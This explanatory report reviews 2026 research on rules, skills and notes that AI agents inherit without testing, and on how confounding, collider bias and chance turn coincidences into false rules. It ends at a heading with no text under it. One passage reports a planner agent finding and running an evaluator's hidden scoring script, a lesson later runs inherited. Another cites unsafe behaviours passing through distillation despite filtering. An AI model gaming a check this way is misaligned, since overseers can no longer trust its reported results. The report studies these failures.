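# The reliability of knowledge that AI agents inherit without testing it, and how wrong rules spread among them

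## What does an AI agent inherit, and from whom?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by using tools. For example, it might open a file, run a command, read the result and then choose what to do next. Agents increasingly start with advice from elsewhere, such as a line in a notes file, a fact in a company's database or a whole stored procedure. That advice may have been written by an earlier session of the same agent or by an agent that a stranger ran for a different purpose. Inherited knowledge means rules, skills or notes that an agent receives and has not tested itself. Much of it is sound, but some rests on a coincidence that the earlier agent mistook for a regular pattern, and sound and unsound knowledge look alike in writing.

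### Why an agent starts from nothing

The language model inside an agent, called its backbone, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the agent works. The rest of the agent consists of the instructions, the tools, the memory and the program that runs the loop. Apart from its training, the model can draw only on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. That text is gone when the session ends. Anthropic says in the first line of the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that every session begins with a fresh context window.

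*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists three places where a lesson can be kept. It can enter the weights through further training, but then nobody can read it, cite it or move it to a different model. It can stay in the context window, where it takes a lot of computation to process and disappears when the session ends. Or the agent can write it to an outside store, such as a text file or a database, and a later session can read it back.

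Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put the outside store into a formula. Write θ for the weights, I for the standing instructions, o_t for what the agent observes at step t, and m_t for whatever it has just retrieved from memory. The next action a_t is then a draw from a probability distribution:

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t)

The terms θ and I are fixed, so earlier work affects an agent's current decision through m_t. Two agents with identical backbone weights can therefore behave differently because one has better notes in memory.

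### From an attempt to a rule and back

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows one lesson from start to finish in an invented case. A coding agent has to make a software project work with a new release of a library. The tests fail, and the agent traces the failure to a function that the new release no longer contains. It replaces the function with its apparent successor throughout the project. The one test it was trying to fix now passes, but the full set of tests shows that something else has broken. The agent undoes the change and adds a small wrapper that supports the new function while preserving the old behaviour, and all the tests pass when it runs them again.

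The record of this attempt, called a trajectory, contains the agent's actions, what it observed, and the outcome. Most of this is of no use to anyone else, so a language model removes the useless parts and condenses the rest into a few lines: reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run the targeted test before the full set, and undo the change if something else breaks. Researchers call the condensing step distillation. Short, general advice of this kind is called a rule, or heuristic. A procedure that an agent can load and follow, in text or in code, is called a skill.

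The system then stores the rule. Later, a new agent starts on another project, with different files and a different broken function. The original patch would be useless there, but the rule still applies. A retrieval program finds the rule, usually because its text resembles the description of the new task, and adds it to the new agent's context before the agent attempts the task. That attempt produces another trajectory, from which a model may distil another rule.

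The agent's rule "Keep edits local" is based on one broad edit that went wrong in the trajectory. The rule does no harm here because most programmers would endorse it, but they would do so after years of seeing other people's software break. Some systems try to do better by distilling from several trajectories together. Luo, Tian and colleagues describe methods that group similar trajectories and extract what they have in common. This guards against the oddities of a single attempt, but less well against those the whole group shares, and a group chosen for similarity will share some.

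Gao and colleagues distinguish records, experience and knowledge, using the example of an agent that buys things on a website. The raw log is a record. It becomes experience when read as an account of what the agent tried and what happened next. It becomes knowledge when somebody states it as a rule for others to use, such as "if a checkout request times out after the agent has submitted the payment, check the order history before trying again." In their account, the rule should also include the conditions under which it applies and the trajectories that support it, but few stored rules include both.

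### Who wrote the note

An agent's closest source of inherited knowledge is its own earlier sessions. Claude Code decides what to save in its notes, which cover the user's preferences, corrections the user has made, work in progress and where to find outside information. At the start of the next conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to these notes, whichever comes first. The new session is in much the same position as a stranger reading the notes, because it gets the text but none of the work that led to it.

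In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen coding agents, each alone, on a simulated island for thirty hours. They wiped the session every hour but let the agents keep their text files. One agent had recorded as a fact that a certain rock could not be placed. A few hours into the run, it tried again from a greater height and succeeded. It then discovered that throwing the rock hard produces new building blocks. The first failure may well have been real, but the agent's note left out the height.

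Many agents read from a shared store and may write to it, so an agent can inherit what others have recorded. GitHub (2026) announced such a store for its coding assistant Copilot, describing it as a move from sessions that start from scratch to knowledge that grows with use. In an example from GitHub's documentation, one agent finds out how a project handles database connections, and a second agent, which reviews code, can later use that fact to spot changes that depart from the pattern. Each fact about a project comes with a pointer to the code that supports it, and Copilot looks up that code before relying on the fact. This is a good safeguard for facts about code, but it can't confirm a claim that a certain kind of attempt tends to fail, because no line of code shows whether that is true.

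Public skill libraries accept skills from anyone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as an instruction document with supporting files, such as scripts or templates, and a description of when to use it. The largest platform in its list, SkillsMP, holds more than 700,000 skills, and SkillNet holds more than 300,000. Human experts write some of these skills, and agents distil others from past runs. This makes little difference to the agent that downloads one, because in either case someone else did the testing, if anyone did. An agent that reads its own notes is usually working in the same project with the same tools, whereas a downloaded skill may have been developed in a different project, with different tools and a different backbone model.

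Knowledge can also pass through the weights when developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), which engineers also call distillation. Filtering the training text is weak protection. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports that students acquired a teacher's preference for owls from training on number sequences alone, with every reference to owls removed. The effect appeared only when the student and teacher had the same or closely matched base models. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of effect in agents, where unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting despite filtering. The rest of this report covers written knowledge, which a person or a program can read.

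### What the heir saves and what it loses

The case for inheritance is mostly that it saves time, money and computing. An agent that learns by trial uses these on every attempt, and an agent without a memory uses them again to relearn what its predecessor already knew. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared agents that kept their history across a series of machine-learning tasks with copies that began each task afresh. They point out that a fresh start shuts out misleading experience but can also force the agent to rediscover useful practices and repeat avoidable mistakes. On tasks that mostly lasted half an hour, one agent that kept its history reached a first working solution about nine minutes sooner on average, but agents that kept their history did not reliably finish with better solutions.

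Developers replace agents within months, as Gao and colleagues observe, and written notes can outlast the model that wrote them. Those notes can help or mislead a new agent, because they mix statements about the world, such as how a website is organised, with statements about the old agent, such as which phrasing worked for its backbone model, and nobody has sorted the two. Gao and colleagues would let a new agent with a different backbone model take over only the statements about the world without fresh testing.

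The losses happen when a rule is written, and are partly by design. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on memory in groups of agents, includes the full instruction for the model that extracts rules. The model may keep at most one rule, and only if an observed result links the agent's choice to progress or to an avoided error. The rule must also remain useful without the names, values, code and wording of the original task. The model must not store unexplained failures.

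These demands are sensible, because a rule full of file names is no help elsewhere and a failure that no one understands invites guesswork. But the "values" that the model strips out can include the conditions on which the rule depends, and a record of many unexplained failures would be useful to a later agent that had begun to suspect the rule was wrong.

Inherited notes can also lose the uncertainty of the original finding. *Auto-Alpha* (2026) describes agents that do financial research and leave notes for one another. One agent used an earlier note to plan a change, and its score rose from 2.954 to 3.345 in the next version. Another note contained a broad explanation of how markets behave based on a single trajectory, which the paper lists as a concern. An agent that receives only the explanation cannot tell that it is based on one run. Gao and colleagues want every stored item to include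 its conditions, its provenance (the record of where it came from and on what evidence) and a status that separates what someone observed from what someone supposed. In practice, they write, conditions and provenance are often missing, and advice about strategy is usually stored as free text that no one has validated.

### A rule about gradients

The running example is an agent that trains many small models to find settings that work. Training changes a model's weights step by step to reduce its error. The gradient measures how steeply, and in which direction, the error changes as each weight changes. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step.

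After a series of runs, the agent notes that runs tend to fail if the gradient spikes early, meaning that its size suddenly jumps far above the usual level. It writes the rule "abort the run if the gradient spikes" into the shared store.

The next agent gets only this seven-word rule. It omits the number of runs, the size of the models, the learning rate, and whether any run spiked and then recovered. It also drops the words "early" and "tend to" from the original observation, which turns a loose association in some past runs into an order to stop.

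The idea behind the rule is plausible enough that engineers have tested a similar one at full scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, examines whether gradient size warns of a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training error. The analysis focuses on a model with 375 billion weights and estimates the chance that a spike begins at a given step from the gradient sizes just before it. It adjusts for how recently and how often the loss had already spiked, and for the time since engineers last restarted the run. Gradient size gave little warning of a spike. This does not refute the agent's rule, since a temporary jump in a huge model's error is a different event from the failure of a small model. But an agent that trains large models could still retrieve the rule, and its seven words don't mention that it came from work on a small one.

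Whether such a rule is any good breaks up into three questions, and people easily run them together.

- **Is the rule true where the agent learned it?** Perhaps runs with a spike really were more likely to fail. Perhaps there were few runs and the pattern was luck, or a learning rate set too high produced both the spikes and the failures.
- **Does it hold where another agent uses it?** A pattern can be perfectly real for small models at one learning rate and vanish for larger models at another.
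- **Does acting on it help?** Suppose that runs with a spike do fail more often, in the old setting and in the new one. Aborting them saves computing, but it also throws away every run that would have recovered, and lowering the learning rate might have rescued some of the others. Whether the rule pays depends on how many runs fall into each group and on what a fresh start costs. A false rule, for its part, can be nearly harmless if gradients in the new setting hardly ever spike.

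## Does inherited knowledge improve an agent's performance?

Inherited knowledge usually helps when it is correct and the new task resembles the old one. The simplest way to measure the effect is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the inherited notes, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the notes. Several groups made this comparison in 2026, and their results ranged from large gains to performance far worse than that of complete beginners.

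### Thirty hours of notes against none

The island agents make a good first case because all thirteen had the same backbone (Claude Opus 4.7) and started in the same world. After their thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four goals unmentioned until then, with one hour and a fresh copy of the island for each goal. Thirteen novices, whose memory files held only a blank template, got the same goals. The Spire in the table is the island's highest point.

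| Goal | 13 agents with 30 hours of notes | 13 agents without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores overall; every agent built higher than 4 |

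The first goal makes it easy to see what the notes contributed. The island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers of five, so an agent that wants a third tower has to know that throwing the rock hard produces more blocks. Almost all the experienced agents had written this down, but a novice could still discover it within the hour. One novice declared that two towers was the maximum, then noticed an extra block near the rock, worked out where it had come from and completed five towers.

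If the notes made no difference, a split as lopsided as 8 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. That would be weak evidence on its own, but the results for the two Spire goals point in the same direction.

The tallest-tower goal is the exception, because the notes gave no general advantage there. Cloos and colleagues suggest that a novice can learn the necessary skill during the hour, which would explain this, but not why two experienced agents built lower towers than the worst novice.

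### Erasing one belief at a time

Cloos and colleagues suspected that some of the notes were false. To test this, they picked an agent, deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from its files and left everything else alone. Then they ran the edited and intact versions five times each on all four goals.

After Agent 2 lost its notes on making blocks with the rock, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other three scores did not change. Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders, had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing them worked better. After this claim was erased, the agent built significantly taller towers.

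Agent 1 had a true note that helped with one goal and hurt with another. The agent had discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the hour, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

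These tests establish that particular notes caused particular gains and losses, but not how common false notes are, because the researchers chose the three memories they reran. Each agent also inherited only its own earlier notes, on the same island and with the same backbone, which is about the easiest case for inheritance. Cloos and colleagues think that sharing notes between agents might correct some errors, since different agents had recorded different false beliefs, but they did not test this.

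### Skills written by another model

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave an agent skills written by a different model and varied only whether the skills were correct. GPT-5.5 wrote the skills in matched pairs, with one correct and one incorrect procedure for the same kind of task. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted the same 30 tasks with the correct skills, with the incorrect skills and without any. The tasks were drawn at random from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The agent succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones.

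On 30 tasks, that is about seven, twelve and six successes. The agent succeeded on five more tasks with the correct skills and one fewer with the wrong ones, a loss that could easily occur on a rerun. The benefit is therefore much better supported than the harm. Five tasks is still a small difference, though, and Wang and colleagues had no task-level or repeated-run data for estimating the uncertainty.

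The test could have revealed little harm, because an agent that succeeds on seven tasks can fail on at most seven more. GPT-5.5 also wrote the errors on request, and they may differ from the mistakes that agents make when they generalise from real trajectories. Because the skills stayed frozen, the test could not show whether a wrong skill leads agents to write more wrong rules.

*Learning by Doing* (2026) provides firmer evidence that inherited knowledge helps. It tested other models with skills compiled from the checked trajectories of a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5. On 97 banking tasks, with four attempts at each, the other models' pass rates ranged from 13.1% to 46.4% without the skills and from 21.6% to 52.8% with them. The strong model itself passed 57.2%. The gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons in four of the eight combinations of model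 and effort setting. On AppWorld, the range rose from 68.5–92.7% to 87.3–98.0%, though the highest scores had little room to improve.

An untested skill can make an agent perform worse than it would with no skill. In *SkillsBench* (2026), three coding agents attempted 87 tasks with human-curated skills, with no skills, and with skills that the agent itself wrote just before starting. The curated skills raised the agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while the agents' own skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points, or about seven to ten tasks. A later run of the same benchmark in *Skill∞* (2026) found smaller effects in the same directions. The score was 45.5% without a skill, 56.4% with a human-curated one and 42.9% with one the agent had generated.

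An agent that writes a skill before its first attempt has no new evidence to put in it, so it can only turn its existing guesses into instructions. It may then follow those instructions more rigidly than it would have followed the guesses.

### Knowledge that is out of date or out of place

The clearest evidence of harm concerns knowledge that used to be right. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, ran 12,624 trials with six models on a simple calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, the calendar's field for invitees was named "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other.

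An agent first completed a task on one version. It then received a similar task on either the same version or the other, and was not told if the version had changed. A comparison group received only the second task. The services accepted outdated requests without an error message, so an agent could create a meeting with nobody invited and report success.

In some trials the documentation gave a range of values but not what they meant, such as whether priority 4 was the highest or the lowest. Agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time in these trials, because their default guess was often right. Valid experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience cut it to 23%.

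These figures allow a rough calculation. Valid experience gains 37 points over having none, and outdated experience loses 40. If a share q of an agent's experience is still valid, using it pays on average only when

37q > 40(1 − q),

which means that q must be above about 52%.

When good documentation is available, inherited experience has to be more reliable to improve performance. With complete documentation, novices could look up the answer and succeeded in 88–100% of runs, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26–49%. Valid experience could therefore add at most 12 points, while outdated experience cost at least 39, so more than three quarters of the experience would have to be valid for it to help on average. The experienced agents could have looked up the answer too, but at most 6% of them searched the documentation before making their first change.

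This is close to a worst case because every task depended on the detail that had changed, whereas most requests to an updated tool would involve details that had stayed the same. The agents were also reusing their own work, which in the main tests came from earlier in the same conversation. Xu and colleagues found the same failure when the experience came from memory files, retrieved notes or stored skills.

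Even up-to-date knowledge can hurt an agent's performance when it is used in a different environment from the one it came from. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tested agents that carried their memory from one test environment to another. Memory from any of three other environments improved results on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, but worsened them on AppWorld. The experiment does not show which parts of the memory caused these effects.

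An agent with a strong underlying model may gain little from other agents' experience. In *XferAgent* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna without memory scored 48.2% on GAIA, a question-answering benchmark. The paper's new method reached 52.2%, but every rival memory method scored below the agent without memory. The best rival fell short by less than one point, so its effect is better described as unhelpful than harmful. With a weaker model, one rival scored slightly higher than the agent without memory.

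### Lessons that accumulate from run to run

In most of these experiments, researchers fixed the stock of knowledge in advance, but Xie (2026) let it grow in *Forage V2*. For each job, a planner agent collects the data, and an evaluator agent decides what a complete collection would contain. Neither can see the other's code. After each run, both write down lessons for later runs.

The system marks every lesson as advice, which a later agent may ignore. It stores a new observation on the same point as a second version beside the first, and never overwrites a lesson. Every new run starts with instructions that include an index of all the lessons.

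The main task was to collect the specifications of every desktop graphics card that NVIDIA released between 1990 and 2024. Six runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced 54 lessons. Xie then ran a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, six times without lessons and six times starting with the stronger model's lessons. With the lessons, average coverage rose from 93.1% to 98.6%, the cost of a run fell from $9.40 to $5.13, and the number of rounds fell from 7.0 to 4.5.

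Much of the saving came from avoiding known problems. Without lessons, the weaker model extracted data from Wikipedia tables, whose layout varies between generations of cards, and then spent several rounds repairing the results. With lessons, it started from a curated list and searched only for what was missing. The stronger model had less to gain because its first run, without lessons, reached full coverage in four rounds. Its later runs also took four.

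The coverage figures call for caution because each run produces its own count of how many products exist. The totals ranged from 320 to 411 in runs without lessons and from 266 to 359 in runs with them. Xie attributes the higher totals to duplicates, which is plausible, but there is no official count to check them against.

The last three runs with lessons all arrived at exactly 266, which Xie treats as the strongest evidence that the lessons improved the agents' judgement. But the runs were not independent, because the evaluator in the final run defended the number by citing earlier entries in the lessons. None of the six Opus runs had ended on 266. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the later runs would have ended on 266 whether they confirmed the number or merely copied it.

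On a much harder mathematics problem, the results were mixed. Five of six runs with lessons produced a usable result, compared with four of six without. Among the usable runs, however, average coverage was 89.9% with lessons and 97.5% without, and only one run with lessons reached 100%, compared with three without. Xie attributes the lower average to simple attempts that would have produced nothing without the lessons. If failed runs count as zero, the average is higher with lessons (75%, compared with 65%), but a single run could account for the difference.

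One bad lesson did spread during development. A planner found the evaluator's hidden scoring script and ran it. The review at the end of the run recorded what the script checked for as a legitimate lesson, and later runs inherited it. Xie discarded the affected experiments and gave the two agents separate workspaces. Marking a lesson as advice allows later agents to ignore it but doesn't show them why they should.

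### Do agents act on what they inherit?

An agent can ignore a rule in its context. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by tampering with agents' stored experience and checking whether their results changed, across four memory systems, 13 backbone models and nine test environments. They distinguished raw experience (whole trajectories) from condensed experience (the rules and summaries distilled from those trajectories).

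Agents reacted strongly to changes in the trajectories and very little to changes in the rules. In one system, which performed simulated household tasks, success fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when the researchers swapped a set of example trajectories for irrelevant ones. When they replaced the rules with meaningless symbols, it barely moved, to 77.6%. (Wang and colleagues likewise found that stored trajectories served agents better than stored rules in most of their settings.)

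To check whether the trajectories were crowding out the rules, Zhao and colleagues ran web tasks with a memory system that stores only rules. Removing the rules lowered success, but garbled rules, irrelevant rules and strings of symbols worked about as well as the real ones. The agents seemed to benefit from having a block of text labelled as experience, more or less regardless of its content.

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons. First, many rules are too vague to guide any particular step. Second, the underlying model gives the rules little weight. An analysis of the prompt found that they consistently influenced the output much less than the agent's current attempt did. Third, the model's existing knowledge is enough for some tasks. On one set of 100 questions, an agent scored 62 with its experience intact and between 63 and 65 with different parts of it altered.

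Agents sometimes misapply a stored rule. In one case, a user asked a shopping agent for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent typed the query, saw a page of unrelated products, followed a rule for incomplete search results and reported that there were no such chargers. Without the rules, the agent typed the same words, pressed Enter and found chargers from $8.99 to $59.99.

All this limits both the benefit and the harm. Let p be the chance that an agent acts on an inherited rule, and q the chance that the rule is right for the task. Let g be the gain from acting on a right rule and ℓ the loss from acting on a wrong one. If a rule that the agent ignores has no effect, the average effect is

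p[qg − (1 − q)ℓ].

The factor p multiplies both the gain and the loss, so an agent that ignores most of its rules gains little from the good ones and loses little from the bad ones. The small loss on AppWorld could therefore mean that the wrong skills were fairly harmless, or that the agent often didn't follow them. Making agents follow their rules more often helps only if the rules are good enough.

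This is only partly reassuring. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, a "corrupt" rule is ordinary advice with some words replaced by error markers. An agent that is unaffected by such a text might still follow a fluent, specific and false rule, as Agent 7 on the island did when it threw its blocks instead of placing them.

Specific procedures seem to be the riskiest knowledge to inherit. *STRATA* (2026) describes a simulated science task in which an agent had to find a living thing. A memory system retrieved a procedure for a goal that looked similar but was the opposite, and the agent followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one backbone and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. *STRATA* concludes that concrete procedures transfer well because an agent can execute them directly, but that this also makes them dangerous, while abstract advice is safer but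 weaker. "Abort the run if the gradient spikes" is concrete because it names an action that an agent can take in one step.

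## How does a coincidence get written down as a rule?

The agent that wrote "abort the run if the gradient spikes" may have read its data correctly and still have written a bad rule. Suppose that it had 40 training runs to learn from, half at a high learning rate and half at a low one, with these hypothetical results:

| Learning rate | Gradient | Runs | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
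| High | Spike | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| High | No spike | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Low | Spike | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Low | No spike | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Both | Spike | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Both | No spike | 20 | 7 | 35% |

At the high learning rate, three-quarters of the runs fail whether or not they have a spike, and at the low rate a quarter do. But in the last two rows, which pool the learning rates, runs with a spike fail almost twice as often as runs without one. An agent that looks only at those two rows will write the rule.

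The pooled figures differ because runs with a spike were more likely to have used the high learning rate. Of the 20 runs with a spike, 16 used the high rate, so their failure rate is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%. Only four of the 20 runs without a spike used the high rate, which gives 35%. The high learning rate causes most of the spikes and, separately, most of the failures. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder, and the link it creates between spikes and failures a spurious correlation.

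The partial correlation measures how much of a link remains after a third factor has explained its share. Write r_SF for the correlation between spikes and failures, r_SL for the one between spikes and the high learning rate, and r_FL for the one between failures and the high learning rate. The partial correlation is then

(r_SF − r_SL · r_FL) / √[(1 − r_SL²)(1 − r_FL²)].

In the table, r_SF is 0.3, r_SL is 0.6 and r_FL is 0.5, so the numerator is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. The learning rate explains the whole link. With 4,000 runs in the same proportions, the agent would have been more confident in the link without getting any closer to finding its cause.

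A new agent inherits the rule and trains only at the low learning rate. Without the rule, 15 of its 20 runs (75%) would succeed. With it, the agent aborts the four runs that spike, three of which would have succeeded, so only 12 (60%) succeed. Seeing those three runs recover might have made the agent doubt the rule, but it aborts them before they can.

The rule predicted correctly in the original mixture but fails when the mixture changes. In the first agent's runs, a spike did mean a 65% chance of failure, whatever the reason, and acting on it could help. Aborting a run can't make it succeed, so the only possible gain is the computing saved. Suppose spikes come so early that an aborted run uses almost no computing. With the rule, the first agent completes 20 runs and 13 succeed (65%), compared with 20 of 40 without it (50%). At the low rate alone, 12 of the new agent's 16 completed runs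 succeed, the same 75% as without the rule. The new agent gets no better return on its computing and loses three runs that would have succeeded.

### Causes that nobody recorded

The first agent could have found its mistake by sorting its runs by learning rate. It could not have done this if it had not logged the learning rate, perhaps because the rate was a default that someone changed halfway through. Statisticians call this problem unmeasured confounding.

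*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of spurious correlations in agents' memories, gives an example from simulated household tasks. Agents that explore a room in a spiral succeed more often than others, because well-tuned agents tend both to explore in spirals and to succeed. The memory doesn't record how well-tuned each agent was, so a later agent that reads it will find plenty of evidence for spirals and none against them.

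### Logs that keep only some of the runs

A log can also create a link that was not in the full set of runs. In the 20 runs at the low learning rate, spikes and failures are unrelated. If the agent logs only notable runs, meaning those with a spike or a failure, the log omits the 12 uneventful successes. It holds four runs with a spike, one of which failed, and four runs without a spike, all of which failed. Spikes then look like a good sign, and the agent could reasonably write the opposite rule, to abort the run if the gradient does not spike.

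This is collider bias, which arises when someone selects cases by a common effect of two things. Here, a run enters the log if it has a spike or a failure. *The Trap of Trajectory* gives an example in which an agent has to chill a tomato and its memory system favors short trajectories. A trajectory can be short because the agent chilled the tomato efficiently or because it picked up the tomato in a lucky place. Among the short trajectories, the pickup place then appears linked to success, although it has no effect.

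Agent memories often select trajectories by outcome on purpose. *The Trap of Trajectory* lists storing only successful trajectories as a source of collider bias, because success then affects what a later agent can see. Such a store also has no failures for comparison, so an agent that finds a habit in most of the stored trajectories can't tell whether the failed ones had it too.

### Too few runs and too many metrics

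Some false rules arise by chance, without any hidden cause. At the low learning rate, a run has a 25% chance of failing. If an agent has seen only two such runs with a spike, there is about a 6% chance that both failed. If a hundred agents each see two such runs, about six will see both fail, and those six are the most likely to write a rule about it.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested what lesson a language model draws from a single unlucky result. He set up 256 simulated jobs, such as sending invoices, each with a choice of two tools. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In one condition, a scripted agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson and chose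 a tool for the next run.

The fresh session also had the full log, so it had good reason to choose the better tool. If a tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 90.0% to 89.7%. But across 11 models, fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note.

Six of the models accounted for most of this, and for the other five Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of ten percentage points or more. The lesson did much less harm when the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another (about 4 points, compared with 18 without it). Without that statement, a recent failure might mean that the tool has just broken, so some of the switching may have been reasonable caution. Still, the lesson gave the reader no evidence beyond what it already had.

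Part of the trouble seems to be that memory systems require a lesson whether or not there is one to learn. The original instructions told the model to write recovery procedures after a failure. When Nakayashiki used the same instructions after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change, readers chose the worse tool only 3.1% of the time. He made both changes at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. It also tested only one lesson, read once, and the agents named a tool without running it.

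An agent can also produce a false rule by looking in too many places. Training software may record dozens of measurements for each run. Suppose that an agent checks 20 useless and independent metrics for a link with failure, at the usual 5% level, which means that each has a 5% chance of appearing linked by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real metrics overlap, which usually lowers the figure. A statistician would correct for checking many metrics, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of metrics. But an agent that skims a log for anything unusual doesn't count its comparisons, and the rule it writes will mention only the metric that stood out.

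Language models may also be too quick to infer causation. Simari and Martinez (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave several models 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to establish that a treatment worked. Every model still tended to infer that it did. Newer models may do better, but a model that distils rules from trajectories has to make the same kind of judgment, usually from fewer cases.

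### How readily agents act on false patterns

*The Trap of Trajectory* also measures what happens when spurious correlations get into an agent's memory. The researchers started with recorded trajectories from four sets of tasks. They split each trajectory at the points where the agent read from or wrote to its memory, and treated the agent's questions, memories, reasoning and responses as variables. They then used a statistical procedure, along with the order of events and the known rules of each environment, to work out which variables could have caused which. Any two variables that were correlated but had no causal path between them were a candidate spurious correlation.

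Each candidate had to pass two checks. In the first, the link had to vanish once the researchers took the common cause into account. For example, visiting the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success in the household tasks. Among tasks of the same type, the correlation fell to 0.03, because visiting the fridge first was mostly a sign that the task was to chill something, and agents tended to succeed at those tasks. In the second check, the researchers replayed or edited trajectories with the suspected cause held constant, to see whether the link disappeared. (For hidden causes they had to use a stand-in, which makes those cases less certain.)

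This produced 21,972 spurious pairs, which the researchers wrote into memory records. They tested agents with four memory systems and without one. The table gives the results for one backbone, Qwen3.6-27B. The ranges cover the memory systems and, in the last two columns, also the three kinds of spurious pattern: recorded confounders, unrecorded ones and collider bias.

| Tasks | Accuracy without memory | Accuracy with memory | Acted on false patterns without memory | Acted on false patterns with memory |
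|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 51.9% | 63.7–86.2% | 7.3–15.8% | 33.2–77.4% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 38.1% | 61.7–82.6% | 9.6–21.4% | 34.8–74.6% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 27.4% | 31.9–74.1% | 7.9–18.5% | 31.8–88.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 29.7% | 44.3–83.5% | 8.9–14.3% | 38.7–86.4% |

Memory improved accuracy in every case, but it also made agents several times more likely to act on a false pattern. On the household tasks, agents using the most accurate memory system were also the most likely to act on each of the three kinds of false pattern. *The Trap of Trajectory* attributes this to memory systems searching for records that resemble the current task, since a record with a false pattern can resemble it as closely as any other.

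The large increase partly results from the test's design, since the researchers put the false patterns in the memory and an agent without memory never saw them. The figures therefore measure how readily an agent acts on such patterns once they are in its memory, not how common they are in ordinary use.

Some answers the benchmark marks as wrong are defensible. One sample question is whether a task will succeed, given that the agent visited the fridge first, and the benchmark counts "yes" as the spurious answer. With a correlation of 0.62, "yes" is a good bet as long as the mix of tasks stays the same, just as failure was a good bet after a spike in the original 40 runs. Other questions are about causes, such as whether systematic note-taking is necessary for an experiment to succeed, and "yes" is a mistake for those. The reported rates do not separate the two kinds of question.

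### The agent that doubled on Tuesday

An agent can pick up a false rule from examples even if nobody writes the rule down. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, sets of solved problems that shared an irrelevant cue. They then tested it with counterfactual questions, which change one feature of the remembered situation. The model should have changed its method when a question kept the cue but called for a different operation, and kept it when a question dropped the cue but called for the same operation.

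In one set, the remembered problems mentioned Tuesday and required the model to double a total. The new problem also mentioned Tuesday, but its instructions were to skip the doubling and give only the combined total. The model's response identified 61 as the correct answer, but the model still doubled it and answered 122. It could evidently do the sum, so the error came from the memory rather than a lack of ability.

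Removing a cue also caused an error. The researchers used the words "per dozen" in every problem in a set, then changed the wording to "for each dozen". The model reached the correct answer, 10, and then multiplied it by 12.

The model began to apply the false rule as it remembered more examples. With one to eight remembered problems, it answered another version of the Tuesday question correctly. With 12 or more, it doubled the answer. The extra examples all had the same flaw, so they added no reason to believe in the link with Tuesday, even though each one seemed to confirm it.

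The model's confidence didn't reveal its mistakes. In two coding questions, it was 96% confident both when it followed the remembered software version and when it wrongly fell back on an older habit. Tran and colleagues got a better signal from the model's internal activity before it answered. On the maths problems, their method scored a false memory higher than a sound one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they designed the memories to mislead, and the largest model they tested had about eight billion weights, so a frontier model might well have ignored the false memories.

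### Lessons drawn from failure

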